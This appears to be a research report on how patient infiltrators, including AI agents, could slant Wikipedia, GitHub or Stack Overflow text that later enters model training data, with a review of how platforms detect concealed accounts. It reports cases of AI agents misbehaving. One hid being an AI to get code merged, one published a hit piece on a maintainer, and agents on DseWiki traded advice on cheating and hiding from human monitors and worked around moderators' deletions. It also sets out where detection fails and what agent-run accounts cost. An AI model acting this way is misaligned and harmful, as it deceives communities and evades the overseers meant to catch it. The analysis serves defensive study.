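PPC Land (2026) reports that Stack Overflow received only 1,442 new questions in July 2026, down from 207,204 in March 2014. The site received 108,981 in all of 2025 and 12,322 in the first seven months of 2026. These counts leave out deleted questions, so the real fall is probably slightly steeper. Competition from chatbots is a major cause, though newcomers had complained of hostile treatment long before chatbots became popular.

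These figures do not cover the people who review posts. The number of reviewers has probably fallen too, but if it fell more slowly than the number of questions, new posts may get closer attention than before. At 47 questions a day, one dedicated person could read everything. A burst of votes from a voting ring would also stand out more on a quiet site.

Stack Overflow's archive holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, far too many for a small community to recheck. A user with 2,000 points can edit other people's answers without review, and an edited answer keeps its earlier votes. A developer who filters training data by votes could therefore keep a slanted revision because readers liked the original. Edits move a question back up the list of recent activity, where someone may notice them, and anyone can read the edit history. But noticing a subtle change to a ten-year-old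 answer usually takes someone who still knows the subject. Checking edits to old, highly rated answers would protect Stack Overflow more than making newcomers wait longer.

### What would carry over to training data

Jia Tan wanted access to computers, and the people behind the malicious packages wanted money. It is therefore an inference that their methods could be used to manipulate training data, and some parts of that inference are more convincing than others.

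An attack on training data would be harder to discover by chance. The XZ backdoor had to run on real machines, and running it caused the delay that Freund noticed. Comments in a program don't run, so if one falsely describes an outdated encryption method as safe, the program works as before and passes all its tests. Reviewers mostly want to know whether code works, so they probably read comments, documentation and commit messages (the short notes that explain each change) less critically.

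Developers may collect this text as well as the code. Comments and documentation are often in the same files or folders as the code, so anyone who copies a repository gets them unless they filter them out. Commit messages and issue discussions are separate from the files, and a developer has to choose to include them. Reputation farming on closed issues would therefore put text into a corpus only if the developer included issue discussions.

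The XZ backdoor would have added almost nothing to a training corpus. Most of it was in compressed files that a text filter would normally discard, and the line that activated it was never in the repository. Jia Tan could hide the code from human readers because it only had to run. Someone trying to influence a model has to leave the text readable, which gives reviewers a chance to notice it.

Trust is also less useful for this purpose, because an attacker could put the same comment in their own repository without spending a year helping Collin. A comment in either place may or may not be enough to change a coding model.

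A maintainer's position would be most useful to a manipulator for changing text that only the maintainer can write, such as official documentation. From January 2024, Jia Tan controlled the XZ website as well as the code. Official documentation may be a model's main source on how to use a small library, and other people copy it into tutorials and answers. A maintainer who recommended an unsafe setting in the documentation could influence a model's advice to programmers about that library, while the software kept working normally.

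## Contributors run by AI

Until recently, a manipulator needed a person to do the honest work that earns a maintainer's access or a good reputation on Wikipedia. An AI agent, a model connected to software that lets it browse websites, edit pages and run programs, can now do some of that work.

A synthetic contributor is an account run mostly by an AI model. It has a stable persona, a lasting memory, and a record of accepted work. The model itself retains nothing between sessions, so the software that runs it provides the memory by saving notes to files and loading them when the next session starts. Someone who pastes chatbot text into Wikipedia isn't running a synthetic contributor, because they still decide what to edit and how to reply.

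To pass as a good Wikipedia editor, an AI-run account would have to notice what an article lacks, cite real sources for what it adds, answer critics sensibly and behave like the same person for months. In 2026, agents clearly managed to notice what articles lacked, but they handled sources and criticism unevenly. Nobody has documented an account that did all four for months.

It is easy to read too much into the known cases. Some show only access, meaning an agent could post. Acceptance is stronger evidence, because someone could have rejected the work but didn't. Persistence means the activity went on for a long time, and intent to deceive means someone deliberately hid what an account was or what it was for.

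### Getting work accepted

The best evidence that maintainers accept contributions from AI agents comes from GitHub. An account called Kai Gritun joined on 1 February 2026 and opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories within two weeks. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* summarises an investigation by the security firm Socket, which found that the account belonged to an AI agent. Maintainers of major projects, including Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, merged some of its changes without knowing that it was an AI agent. The agent also discussed its code with reviewers and revised it.

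The agent told Nolan Lawson, a maintainer who works at Socket, in an email that it was an AI, but neither its GitHub account nor its commercial website disclosed this. It was emailing maintainers to sell services and used its merged code as credentials, so the motive was apparently commercial. Nothing suggests that the code was harmful.

Apostol compares this to how the XZ Utils attacker, known as Jia Tan, built trust, but says it is faster. The comparison holds for the first few patches, but Jia Tan needed more than a year to get direct access to the XZ code, and a merged pull request gives its author no power over a project. A merged pull request would, however, meet one of GitHub's planned conditions for exempting contributors from its limits on pull requests.

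Wikipedia's editors caught a similar agent much sooner. In early March 2026 an account called TomWikiAssist began writing articles, mostly about AI safety. Its operator, the technology executive Bryan Jacobs, had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* calls one of the articles, on Long Bets, a competent summary that could pass a casual review. But the volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then disclosed that it was built with Anthropic's model Claude, and an editor blocked the account.

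404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent said that its edits cited verifiable sources. That is weak evidence, since a model can easily make the same claim about sources it never opened. The agent was detected quickly, but that doesn't prove much about agents in general, because a sentence added to an old article probably gets less scrutiny than a new article.

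On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had made AI-written edits to a range of articles and ignored warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. That suggests an attempt to hide, but editors still noticed and blocked the account.

### Taking criticism

The most notorious case involved matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, whose developers require a human who understands the change to be involved in any new code. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed a pull request from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. According to Shambaugh's account in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the post combined research into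 his personal information with invented details. The agent later published an apology.

The anonymous operator eventually came forward and described the agent as a "social experiment". The agent ran scheduled tasks to find projects, submit code and answer comments, and kept its memory in files. The operator mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

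How much of this the agent did by itself is disputed. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the attack looked like something such an agent might do, but noted that a person could easily prompt one to do it. Shambaugh's follow-up on The Shamblog, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, includes activity records that show 59 hours of continuous work, with the attack published eight hours in. After hearing from the operator, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instructions, according to the AI Incident Database. Shambaugh gave a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the post and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

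The agent did not behave like a contributor attempting slow manipulation. It drew worldwide attention to itself, whereas a patient infiltrator would have thanked Shambaugh and moved on to another project. The case also isn't evidence of a concealed persona, because the agent made no secret of being an AI. Even if it had tried to hide this, working for 59 hours without a break would have revealed it.

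TomWikiAssist also reacted badly to criticism. After it was blocked, the agent posted a complaint on its talk page that accused an editor of incivility and harassment and cited the relevant Wikipedia policies. It then wrote blog posts about the dispute, although Gizmodo reports that Jacobs admitted to 404 Media that he "might have suggested" the subject.

These outbursts may reflect the operators' choices more than the limits of what agents can do. MJ Rathbun's configuration file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down. Kai Gritun's polite revisions show that an agent can take technical criticism well enough to get code merged. A manipulator would presumably configure an agent to be polite and monitor it more closely.

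### Lasting for months

According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment on r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers used dozens of accounts with false personas to post AI-written replies without saying so.

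404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the researchers' AI-run accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on Reddit. Some posed as a rape victim, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter or a worker at a domestic violence shelter. For some replies, a second model first guessed the other user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts.

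This is clear evidence of intent to deceive, but the intent was the researchers'. They also read every comment before posting it, to check that it was harmless, so the experiment doesn't show that agents could have run the accounts alone. The website Administrata reports that Reddit's automated spam filters "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users without telling the accounts' owners. Reddit banned the rest after the experiment became public.

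The other 13 accounts got past the filters on a busy, well-moderated forum. Their comments were also on a site that matters for training, since OpenAI has an agreement to train models on Reddit content, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) notes. But the experiment didn't test whether an account could build trust over time, the skill a Wikipedia infiltrator needs most, because each reply could succeed or fail separately and nobody had to trust an account with any rights.

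The researchers said they could not have done the study if they had disclosed that they were using AI. The forum's moderators replied that they often help researchers but could not accept the secret manipulation of their members. 404 Media reports that the university's ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, though its advice was not binding, and that the researchers eventually decided not to publish. Critics of the University of Minnesota's Linux patches had also objected to the lack of consent.

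Agents have also operated for long periods with little human help, on a site that hardly anyone was watching. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a private message board for about two months. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, which exchanged advice on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others.

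The DseWiki case shows that many agents can sustain a shared activity through notes, even if each agent remembers little. It also shows concealment, although about half the accounts had names that openly referred to OpenAI. It doesn't show that a community would accept agents' contributions, because the agents weren't trying to improve the wiki and its moderators removed the pages once they noticed them.

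### Access without trust

The activity that the Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2026 was even less like slow manipulation. The foundation said that agents it believes OpenAI operated had edited its wikis without seeking the approval that bots need. But none of the edits were on pages visible to general readers, and almost all were tests in "sandboxes", areas set aside for practice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026).

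A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool. The foundation believes the agents were trying to use the tool to fetch data from other websites, and says they tried and failed to do the same with a note-taking service. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) also reports millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. None of this activity involved slanting an article or earning an editor's trust.

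The foundation's remark about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity" is more relevant, because these agents made little effort to look human and the foundation still found it hard to work out who ran them. It began looking only after reports of similar behaviour elsewhere.

Agents can also be openly hostile. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of the software company Datadog describe hackerbot-claw, an agent that sent malicious contributions to several open-source projects in early 2026. It attacked the projects' automated tasks without first building a track record.

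| Case | Acceptance | Persistence | Intent to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai Gritun | Yes, some code merged | Two weeks | Did not disclose being an AI on GitHub |
| TomWikiAssist | Little, as volunteers soon flagged the work | Days before the block | Unclear, and the agent disclosed when challenged |
| HermeneuticMind | None known | Unknown | Probable, given the proxies |
| MJ Rathbun | Rejected by matplotlib | 59 hours without a break | None about being an AI |
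| Zurich accounts | Users debated with them, but gave them no rights | Four months, with human review | Yes, by the researchers |
| OpenAI agents on DseWiki | None | Two months, as a group | Yes, towards human monitors |
| OpenAI agents on Wikimedia sites | None | Unclear | Suspected misuse of tools, but no slanted articles |

In all seven cases an AI agent gained access, which is easy on open sites. Only Kai Gritun won real acceptance while concealing that it was an AI, and only for two weeks. However, the table would not include an agent that behaved well and never disclosed that it was an AI, and most of the agents in it ran on models that developers have since improved on.

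### What 500 edits would cost

An account needs 500 edits to become extended confirmed on Wikipedia. Suppose that for each edit a model reads 150,000 tokens, which covers the article, a few sources and a good deal of rereading as it works, and writes 5,000. Suppose also that it costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. These are round figures for a strong commercial model, not a quotation from any developer's price list. Then:

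cost per edit = 0.15 × $5 + 0.005 × $25 = about $0.88

So 500 edits would cost about $440. Throwing away half the drafts would double that to about $880, while using a model at a tenth of the price would cut the $440 to $44. Having a person check each edit, as the Zurich researchers did with their comments, would add a little over eight hours of work at a minute per edit, or about $170 at $20 an hour.

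In the earlier cost model, the same edits took a person 83 hours and cost about $1,700. Saving roughly $1,000 is negligible for a government and small for a PR firm, but the savings matter more for large numbers of accounts. Preparing 100 accounts by hand would take one person about four years of full-time work, while agents could do it for about $44,000, plus the cost of any checking the operator wanted.

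Agents would save much less calendar time. An account that makes five or six edits a day needs about three months to reach 500 edits. An agent could make them all in a weekend, but so many edits from a new account would probably attract attention.

### Whether writing was ever the obstacle

One objection is that writing was never the main difficulty in running concealed accounts. Each account still needs an internet connection that doesn't link it to the others, and false claims still need believable sources. Accounts with one operator also tend to share habits. The record on Wikipedia mostly supports this objection, since two networks were exposed partly by signs that better writing would not have hidden. Shared devices and locations helped to expose the accounts that rewrote Amish Shah's article, and repeated use of the same weak websites helped to expose Wiki-PR.

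Running many accounts on one model could strengthen the habits they share, since the accounts may use the same phrases, pick the same kinds of gap to fill and make the same mistakes. Investigators might also mistake honest strangers who use the same model for a network.

The objection is weaker on sources. An account can cite real newspapers whether it is doing honest work or slanting an article by selecting true facts. The accounts that removed criticism of AGRA didn't need to invent sources, because they were mostly deleting text. Finding believable sources is a serious obstacle only for someone who wants to add a claim that no reputable outlet has published.

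Cheap labour also makes banned accounts much cheaper to replace, though a slanted edit is no less likely to expose an account, and one exposed account is no less likely to lead to the rest. A ban that once wiped out 83 hours of somebody's work would cost the operator a few hundred dollars. The replacements would take three months to be ready, but the operator could prepare them in advance.

Researchers who warn about coordinated AI personas argue instead that the shared habits will fade. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of collaborating agents that adapt and imitate human social behaviour. Older bots often gave themselves away by repeating one another, but agents that adjust to the people around them could pursue a shared aim while behaving differently from one another. The paper also cites research in which people rated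 AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones.

That research concerns readers' impressions of a text, which is an easier test than months of scrutiny by editors who can see an account's full history. The reply also does not address internet connections. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which is about political persuasion in Africa, is more cautious about the timing. It calls such swarms a plausible near-future development and their full capabilities "emerging rather than entrenched". It recommends that researchers look for measurable signs of swarms, such as persistence, adaptation and the division of tasks between accounts. The DseWiki agents showed some persistence and coordination, but very little disguise.

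Most of the objection doesn't apply to a manipulator with only one account. There are no other accounts to link it to or compare its habits with, and if the target is an article about a minor chemical supplier, a few real sources may be enough. The manipulator mainly needs an agent that can go several months without starting an argument, inventing a source or announcing that it is an AI. Nobody has published a test of whether an agent can do this.

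## How sites find and remove concealed accounts

Most of Wikipedia's defences check for haste, repetition or weak sources, and a patient account that follows the rules shows few signs of these. Suppose an editor with two years of good work edits the article on a minor chemical supplier, cutting a paragraph about a pollution fine down to one clause and adding two sentences about the company's clean-up, with a real newspaper as the source. The result is slanted, but an honest editor could have made either change.

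### The first checks

Software checks the edit before any person does. Edit filters compare it with known patterns of abuse, such as a new account blanking a page, and can block it. Other programs score how likely the edit is to be vandalism, using clues such as swearing, the amount of text removed and the editor's record. A bot called ClueBot NG reverts the highest-scoring edits, often within seconds. Its operators set the threshold high so that it rarely reverts a good edit, which leaves many bad ones for people to catch. The chemical edit would get a low score because it is short, tidy and sourced, and the editor's two years of good work would lower the score further.

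Some volunteers patrol a live list of recent changes, and many editors keep watchlists of articles they care about. The Wikimedia Foundation's *We 4.8.3 cont'd Post-TA enwiki Sentiment Survey* gives a rough idea of how many people do this work. In January 2026, about 12,000 users with no special access to technical data reverted at least one edit by someone who wasn't logged in. But a patroller with many edits to check will probably pass over a tidy edit by a familiar name. Someone who remembered the fine and had the article on a watchlist would notice the edit at once, but an article about a minor chemical supplier may have no such reader.

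Outside investigators often start from the article instead. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Investigate Wikipedia* lists "too much content relative to notability" among the most reliable signs of inauthentic editing, since people rarely write at length about an unimportant subject without a reason. Checking for this is a good way to find promotional articles, but it would not find the chemical edit or the deletions from the AGRA article, because removing criticism makes an article shorter.

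Page protection would not stop the edit either. It prevents new accounts from editing contested articles, but this account passed the 30-day and 500-edit thresholds long ago. Few people would think to protect an article about a chemical supplier anyway.

Wikipedia's source rules are a more demanding test. Claims need support from published sources that the community considers reliable, and editors maintain lists of outlets to avoid. Miller and colleagues' interviewees said that paid editors get around this by paying low-quality news sites to publish an article, which they then cite. One interviewee considered the repeated use of dubious sources a good sign of paid editing. The editor in the example cites a real newspaper, which complies with the source rules. The rules also help editors catch bad additions much more than bad deletions, since a missing fact has no footnote to check.

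### Investigating the account

If someone becomes suspicious of an account, the next step is to investigate it. Wikipedia lets people have several accounts but forbids using them to deceive. Its sockpuppetry policy also covers people who revive old, unused accounts ("sleepers") as if they were someone else's, or who persuade friends to open accounts and support them in a dispute.

Any editor can open a sockpuppet investigation but must post evidence, usually pairs of edits that suggest two accounts belong to one person. An administrator or a clerk who specialises in these cases reviews the evidence. If the behaviour is suspicious but inconclusive, a checkuser can compare the accounts' internet addresses and other technical data. Miller and colleagues counted 52 checkusers in 2022. Checkusers need a reason to look, and the software keeps the data for only about three months, so they may be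 unable to compare two accounts that one person used a year apart.

Under Wikipedia's guide to filing sockpuppet investigations, checkusers also don't publicly connect an account to an IP address or check people who ask to be checked to prove their innocence. Suspicions about administrators go to the Arbitration Committee. These limits protect editors' privacy, which is very important to someone writing about their own government.

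This process works by linking accounts, so it has almost no way to detect a manipulator who uses only one. Even if a manipulator uses ten, investigators can compare accounts only after another editor suspects at least two of them.

One of Miller and colleagues' interviewees said that people who accuse someone of being a state agent are more likely to be sanctioned than the person they accuse. Discouraging such accusations is reasonable, because most editors with strong views on a war are not state agents, but it also makes an account with a long, clean record harder to challenge.

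Since August 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation has been building a tool to find suspicious accounts without waiting for a complaint. According to the foundation's *Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers*, the tool uses signals of fraud and abuse to suggest accounts for checkusers to investigate. The foundation has not published the signals, which makes them harder to avoid, but outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tool would detect patient manipulators or only clumsy ones.

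People who hide their identities can become investigators themselves. A Wikipedia editor known as Essjay became a checkuser, a role with access to private data about other editors, while falsely claiming several university degrees. Essjay seems to have wanted respect rather than influence over articles, but an infiltrator in that role could have seen the same data and learned how investigations work.

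### Blocking and cleaning up

When an investigation succeeds, administrators can block all the related accounts at once. Mantzarlis (2026), in *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia*, reports that Wikipedia has identified almost 28,000 people who ran groups of accounts for deceptive purposes. This is good evidence that the system catches many people, but it doesn't show how many it misses.

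Removing what concealed accounts wrote is harder than removing the accounts. Wikipedia's rules let anyone undo edits that a banned person makes through a new account, without having to show that the edits are bad. The rule doesn't cover edits the person made before the ban. Editors have to judge those one by one, and a slow manipulator will have made most of the slanted ones before anyone was suspicious.

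The 86 blocked editors in Miller and colleagues' study of the Russo-Ukrainian war article had made 794,771 edits across Wikipedia, an average of about 9,200 each. At one minute per edit, checking them all would take one person more than six years of full-time work. Most of the edits were probably harmless, and undoing them all would damage thousands of articles. Checking only the edits on the subject the manipulator cared about would be more realistic, but it requires knowing that subject.

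Wikipedia keeps nearly everything, which helps investigators greatly. Claire Wilmot, who exposed Portland's editing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, told Mantzarlis that the public records were a "huge body of evidence that could corroborate what my sources were saying". An investigator who learns a client's name in 2026 can find edits from 2020, see which accounts made them and look up everything else those accounts did. Manipulators therefore have to evade future investigators as well as present ones. The history is much less useful for finding the first lead, which in Wilmot's case came from former employees.

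### How long bad edits last

Wikipedia editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, as Carlini and colleagues reported, but most vandalism is crude. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied more than 20,000 hoax articles on the English Wikipedia. Editors flagged about 90% of them within an hour of a patroller's first review, but about 1% lasted for more than a year. That 1% is probably an underestimate, because the study could include only hoaxes that somebody eventually found.

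Hoaxes that lasted were generally longer than those that failed and looked more like ordinary articles. They still tended to have fewer links to other Wikipedia articles than genuine articles did, and they usually came from newer accounts. People shown a hoax next to a genuine article picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that used the links and the author's record as well as the text was right 86% of the time. A patient manipulator would weaken two of those clues by using an old account and linking the article properly, as Zhemao did with the 200 articles of invented Russian history.

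An entirely invented article is also easier to recognise than a slanted sentence in a real one. There seem to be no comparable figures for how long slanted but sourced sentences survive, partly because editors disagree about which sentences are slanted. The AGRA deletions lasted at least four years, but that is only one case and may not be typical.

A simple model suggests why the subject matters so much. Suppose each reader who knows the subject has a probability p of noticing a slanted edit and correcting it. Then:

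chance that the edit survives n knowledgeable readers = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, an edit has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 such readers and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. An article on a presidential candidate might get 500 such readers in a day. If the chemical supplier's article gets five a year, the edit has about an 82% chance of lasting four years. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Wikipedia can correct popular articles very well and obscure ones poorly without anyone being careless.

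### Finding sockpuppets with machine learning

Researchers have tried to link accounts automatically. For *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) collected 23,610 investigations from Wikipedia's public archive. For each one, they gathered the confirmed sockpuppets' edits and, for comparison, other people's edits to the same articles over the same period. Their program uses the article's title and the edit summary (the editor's short note describing the change), but not the change itself.

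Earlier programs were trained on many pooled cases to recognize sockpuppets in general. Raszewski and De Kock instead adapted a model to each case. They treated the account with the most edits as the main suspect, trained the model on that account's edits, and tested whether it could pick out edits by the same person's other accounts. Investigators work in a similar way, often starting with one suspect and a list of accounts that may be linked to it.

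A suspect may have written very little, so the researchers first built a model that could learn anyone's habits from a few examples. They trained a copy of the model on one past investigation, moved the original's parameters a fifth of the way towards the copy's, and repeated this with thousands of other investigations.

Only 13,549 investigations had enough edits for the experiments, and the researchers kept 1,355 of these for testing. The program was correct for 69.4% of the edits it attributed to sockpuppets (its precision) and found 70.8% of the sockpuppets' edits (its recall). A version without the special starting point had a precision of 59.7% and almost the same recall, so the starting point mainly reduced false accusations.

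The precision figure depends on the share of sockpuppet edits in the test, which was about a third. If the share were only 1% and the program made errors at the same rates, roughly 4% of the edits it flagged would come from sockpuppets. Raszewski and De Kock accept that the program can't replace human investigators, and suggest using it as extra evidence or to decide which accounts deserve a closer look. About a quarter of the edits had no summary, and the program did poorly with people who wrote only conventional ones. The researchers did not test AI-written summaries, which could give each account a different style.

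### The FISSION experiment

*FISSION* (Yang, Nieweglowski and Yaish, 2026) used Raszewski and De Kock's data for a broader task. Its program has to decide whether any given account is a sockpuppet, without a suspect to start from.

The program first trains on accounts without labels showing which are sockpuppets. It cuts each account's history into two to ten consecutive pieces, then learns to describe pieces similarly if they come from the same account and differently if they don't. To do this, it has to find habits that persist, such as the hours when someone edits or how often they return to the same page. A simple classifier then uses known sockpuppets to learn which habits go with sockpuppetry. Labels are scarce, but the classifier doesn't need many. Among accounts with at least ten edits, it was right 94.6% of the time after training on 1,293 labelled accounts, and 95.3% with all the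 labels.

Yang and colleagues then extended the method to all 3,312,087 accounts in the data, using simpler models for those with short histories. About 4% of the accounts were known sockpuppets. Precision was 91.1% and recall 74.5%, which works out at about 99,000 sockpuppets found and 9,700 other accounts wrongly flagged. (Accuracy was 98.7%, but a program that never flagged anyone would score 96%.)

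These results look much better than Raszewski and De Kock's, but the two tasks are too different to compare directly, and there are several reasons to expect worse results on a new operator. The most important is that Yang and colleagues kept each account entirely in either the training set or the test set, but couldn't do the same for operators because the data don't record which accounts belonged to the same person. If one person ran 50 accounts, the program may have trained on 40 of them and been tested on the other ten. Good results on those ten would suggest that the program can catch a known operator's next account, but would be weak evidence that it can catch a new operator.

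The way Raszewski and De Kock collected their data may also have helped the program. For sockpuppets, they collected the accounts' contributions, but for everyone else they sampled individual edits from the same articles. An honest editor with 20,000 edits might therefore appear in the data with only two, made years apart on unrelated pages, while a sockpuppet's two edits might be minutes apart on the same page. The program could tell these histories apart by the timing and pages of the edits, without detecting deception.

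Two of the results fit this explanation. Among accounts with at least ten edits, removing the measures of page focus and edit timing lowered accuracy by 10.4 percentage points, while removing the wording of edit summaries lowered it by only 0.5. Accuracy also depended surprisingly heavily on the number of recorded edits. The program ranked a random sockpuppet above a random ordinary account 68% of the time for accounts with one edit, which made up 73.9% of the total, and 94% of the time for accounts with two. Guessing would give 50%. A second edit reveals little about someone's lasting habits, so part of that increase probably comes from how the accounts were sampled.

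Yang and colleagues acknowledge the overlap between operators and say they chose parts of the extended method after seeing overall results. A convincing test would use complete histories for everyone and exclude some operators from training entirely.

### Learning only from people who were caught

Both programs learned to identify sockpuppets from accounts that Wikipedia's investigators had already caught. If investigators mostly catch careless people, the programs learn to recognise carelessness. A skilled infiltrator whom nobody has caught appears in the data as an honest editor, so flagging that account would count as an error.

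The known sockpuppets in the FISSION data are very unlike slow manipulators. Half had fewer than ten recorded edits. Among those with at least ten, the median was 33 edits, far below the 500 needed for extended confirmed rights. A program could detect such accounts very well and still miss a manipulator with two years of varied, useful work.

Wikimedia researchers recognised this problem when they considered building their own detector. They expected a model trained on known cases to lean towards abusive accounts "that also happen to be sockpuppets", and to raise many false alarms. They preferred a tool that takes one account and lists others that behave similarly, which a checkuser would then judge. This approach seems more promising against networks that act slowly, because a long history gives the tool more to compare.

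ISD's *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024) proposes comparing the meaning of edits and examining accounts whose edits are extremely similar. This could reveal accounts that push the same claim in different words, although honest people who share a view would also look alike. ISD found automation difficult even on such an open site, because researchers had to search user pages and old investigations by hand to learn who ran each account. It recommends connecting any automated method to Wikipedia's existing human investigations.

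Public histories let later researchers look again for manipulation that earlier checks missed. Anyone who develops a better detector in 2030, for example, can run it over every edit since Wikipedia's early years.

### Rules on AI-written text

Wikipedia's editors have recently made it easier to remove AI-written text without proving that it is wrong. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes a rule that let administrators quickly delete AI-generated articles that met certain criteria. In March 2026 editors went further with a guideline that prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite article content, with a few exceptions. One exception lets editors ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own.

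Wikipedia's old guideline prohibited only using AI to write new articles from scratch, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, worried about AI agents as well as people using chatbots, since an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that editors were "being overwhelmed" by reports about AI-written material.

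The separate rule that bots need approval also lets volunteers stop an agent without first checking hundreds of claims. The rule was enough to justify blocking TomWikiAssist, as the agent accepted on its blog, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*.

Both rules, however, depend on someone recognising that an AI made the edit. That is fairly easy with a long article in a chatbot's usual style, but much harder with two sentences added to an old article, and a deletion contains no text to recognise. The rules will probably greatly reduce careless AI use, but have less effect on an operator who keeps an agent's edits short and infrequent.

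### Temporary accounts

Another recent change has made some address checks harder. People who edited Wikipedia without logging in used to appear under their IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. Kolbe and colleagues reported that the English Wikipedia would switch to temporary accounts on 4 November 2025, which would hide these addresses from everyone except administrators and some other trusted users. About 780 people can now see them.

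*Temporary account IP viewer* explains that a temporary account lasts three months from the first edit and is tied to a cookie, a small file in the user's browser. Someone who edits from a phone and a laptop therefore looks like two people to an ordinary patroller. Outsiders can still compare the links that unregistered editors add, as Miller and colleagues did, but they can no longer look up the IP address behind an edit.

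So far the change doesn't seem to have done much harm. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compared 30 days before the change with 30 days after and found no significant difference in edits, new registrations or total blocks, although a smaller share of the blocks applied to IP addresses. The Foundation's *Pull and normalize data from enwiki SPI* examined how long sockpuppet investigations take and found nothing "obviously detrimental".

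This evidence is weaker than it looks. The second analysis could include only closed investigations, so it would miss slow ones that were still open. A steady number of blocks could mean that abuse hasn't changed, or that it has increased and editors catch a smaller share of it. In April 2026 the foundation asked patrollers in a survey whether their work had become harder. It received 676 responses, which it has analysed internally.

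For a slow manipulator the change makes little difference. Registered accounts always had hidden addresses, and someone who wants a reputation needs to register.

### GitHub and Stack Overflow

GitHub's limits on pull requests mostly restrict volume. They would stop an agent that opens 100 pull requests in two weeks, as Kai Gritun did, but not someone who sends one good patch a month.

Some projects now ask for a personal recommendation instead. Vouch, a tool that the developer Mitchell Hashimoto released in 2026, lets a project keep a list of people whom a trusted member has vouched for and turn away contributions from anyone else. The project can also denounce people and use other projects' lists. This replaces an automatic threshold with a person's judgement, which should stop most low-effort agents. But Lasse Collin would surely have vouched for Jia Tan. Shared lists also let someone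 earn trust in a lenient project and use it in an important one.

GitHub projects have a defence that Wikipedia lacks, because anyone can test what code does, as Andres Freund did with XZ. Developers could also have found the line that activated the backdoor by comparing the packaged release with the public repository, which doesn't require trusting the maintainer. Neither method helps with misleading comments or documentation.

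Stack Overflow's automatic checks for fake votes work best against people who want points quickly, for instance when one account votes for another's posts many times in a row. The checks can't detect someone who earns votes by writing good answers, because those votes are real.

Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers in December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT's release, because many of them looked good but were wrong. In 2023 the company told moderators to stop suspending people only on suspicion of using AI, saying that moderators were punishing many honest users by mistake. Many moderators went on strike for about two months, arguing that the new instructions made the ban almost impossible to enforce. Both sides had a point, since nobody could reliably tell whether a person or a model had written an answer. Moderators would be especially unlikely to suspect a patient manipulator who checks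 and corrects a model's answers before posting them.

### The cost to honest newcomers

Stricter checks also affect people who have done nothing wrong. The number of people making at least five edits a month on the English Wikipedia peaked at about 50,000 in 2007, then fell by more than a third before levelling off. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) found that Wikipedia's quality-control tools and rules were an important cause of the decline, because they turned away well-meaning newcomers along with vandals.

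Requirements such as a higher edit count or a personal recommendation tend to exclude honest people with little time before they exclude a determined manipulator. A government or PR firm can budget for a few months of waiting, while a retired chemist who wants to correct one article may give up.

Losing newcomers also makes obscure articles easier to manipulate, because these articles depend most on corrections from the few readers who know the subject. The retired chemist might have been the only person in years to read the article on the chemical supplier and know that the fine was missing.

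## From an edit to a training corpus

The slanted article on the chemical supplier can affect a model only if a developer copies it while the slant is still there and keeps it through several rounds of cleaning. Cleaning is likely to remove text from most of the web. Developers clean Wikipedia's text much more lightly, so the slant's effect depends mostly on whether it lasts until someone copies the site.

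### Snapshots, crawls and feeds

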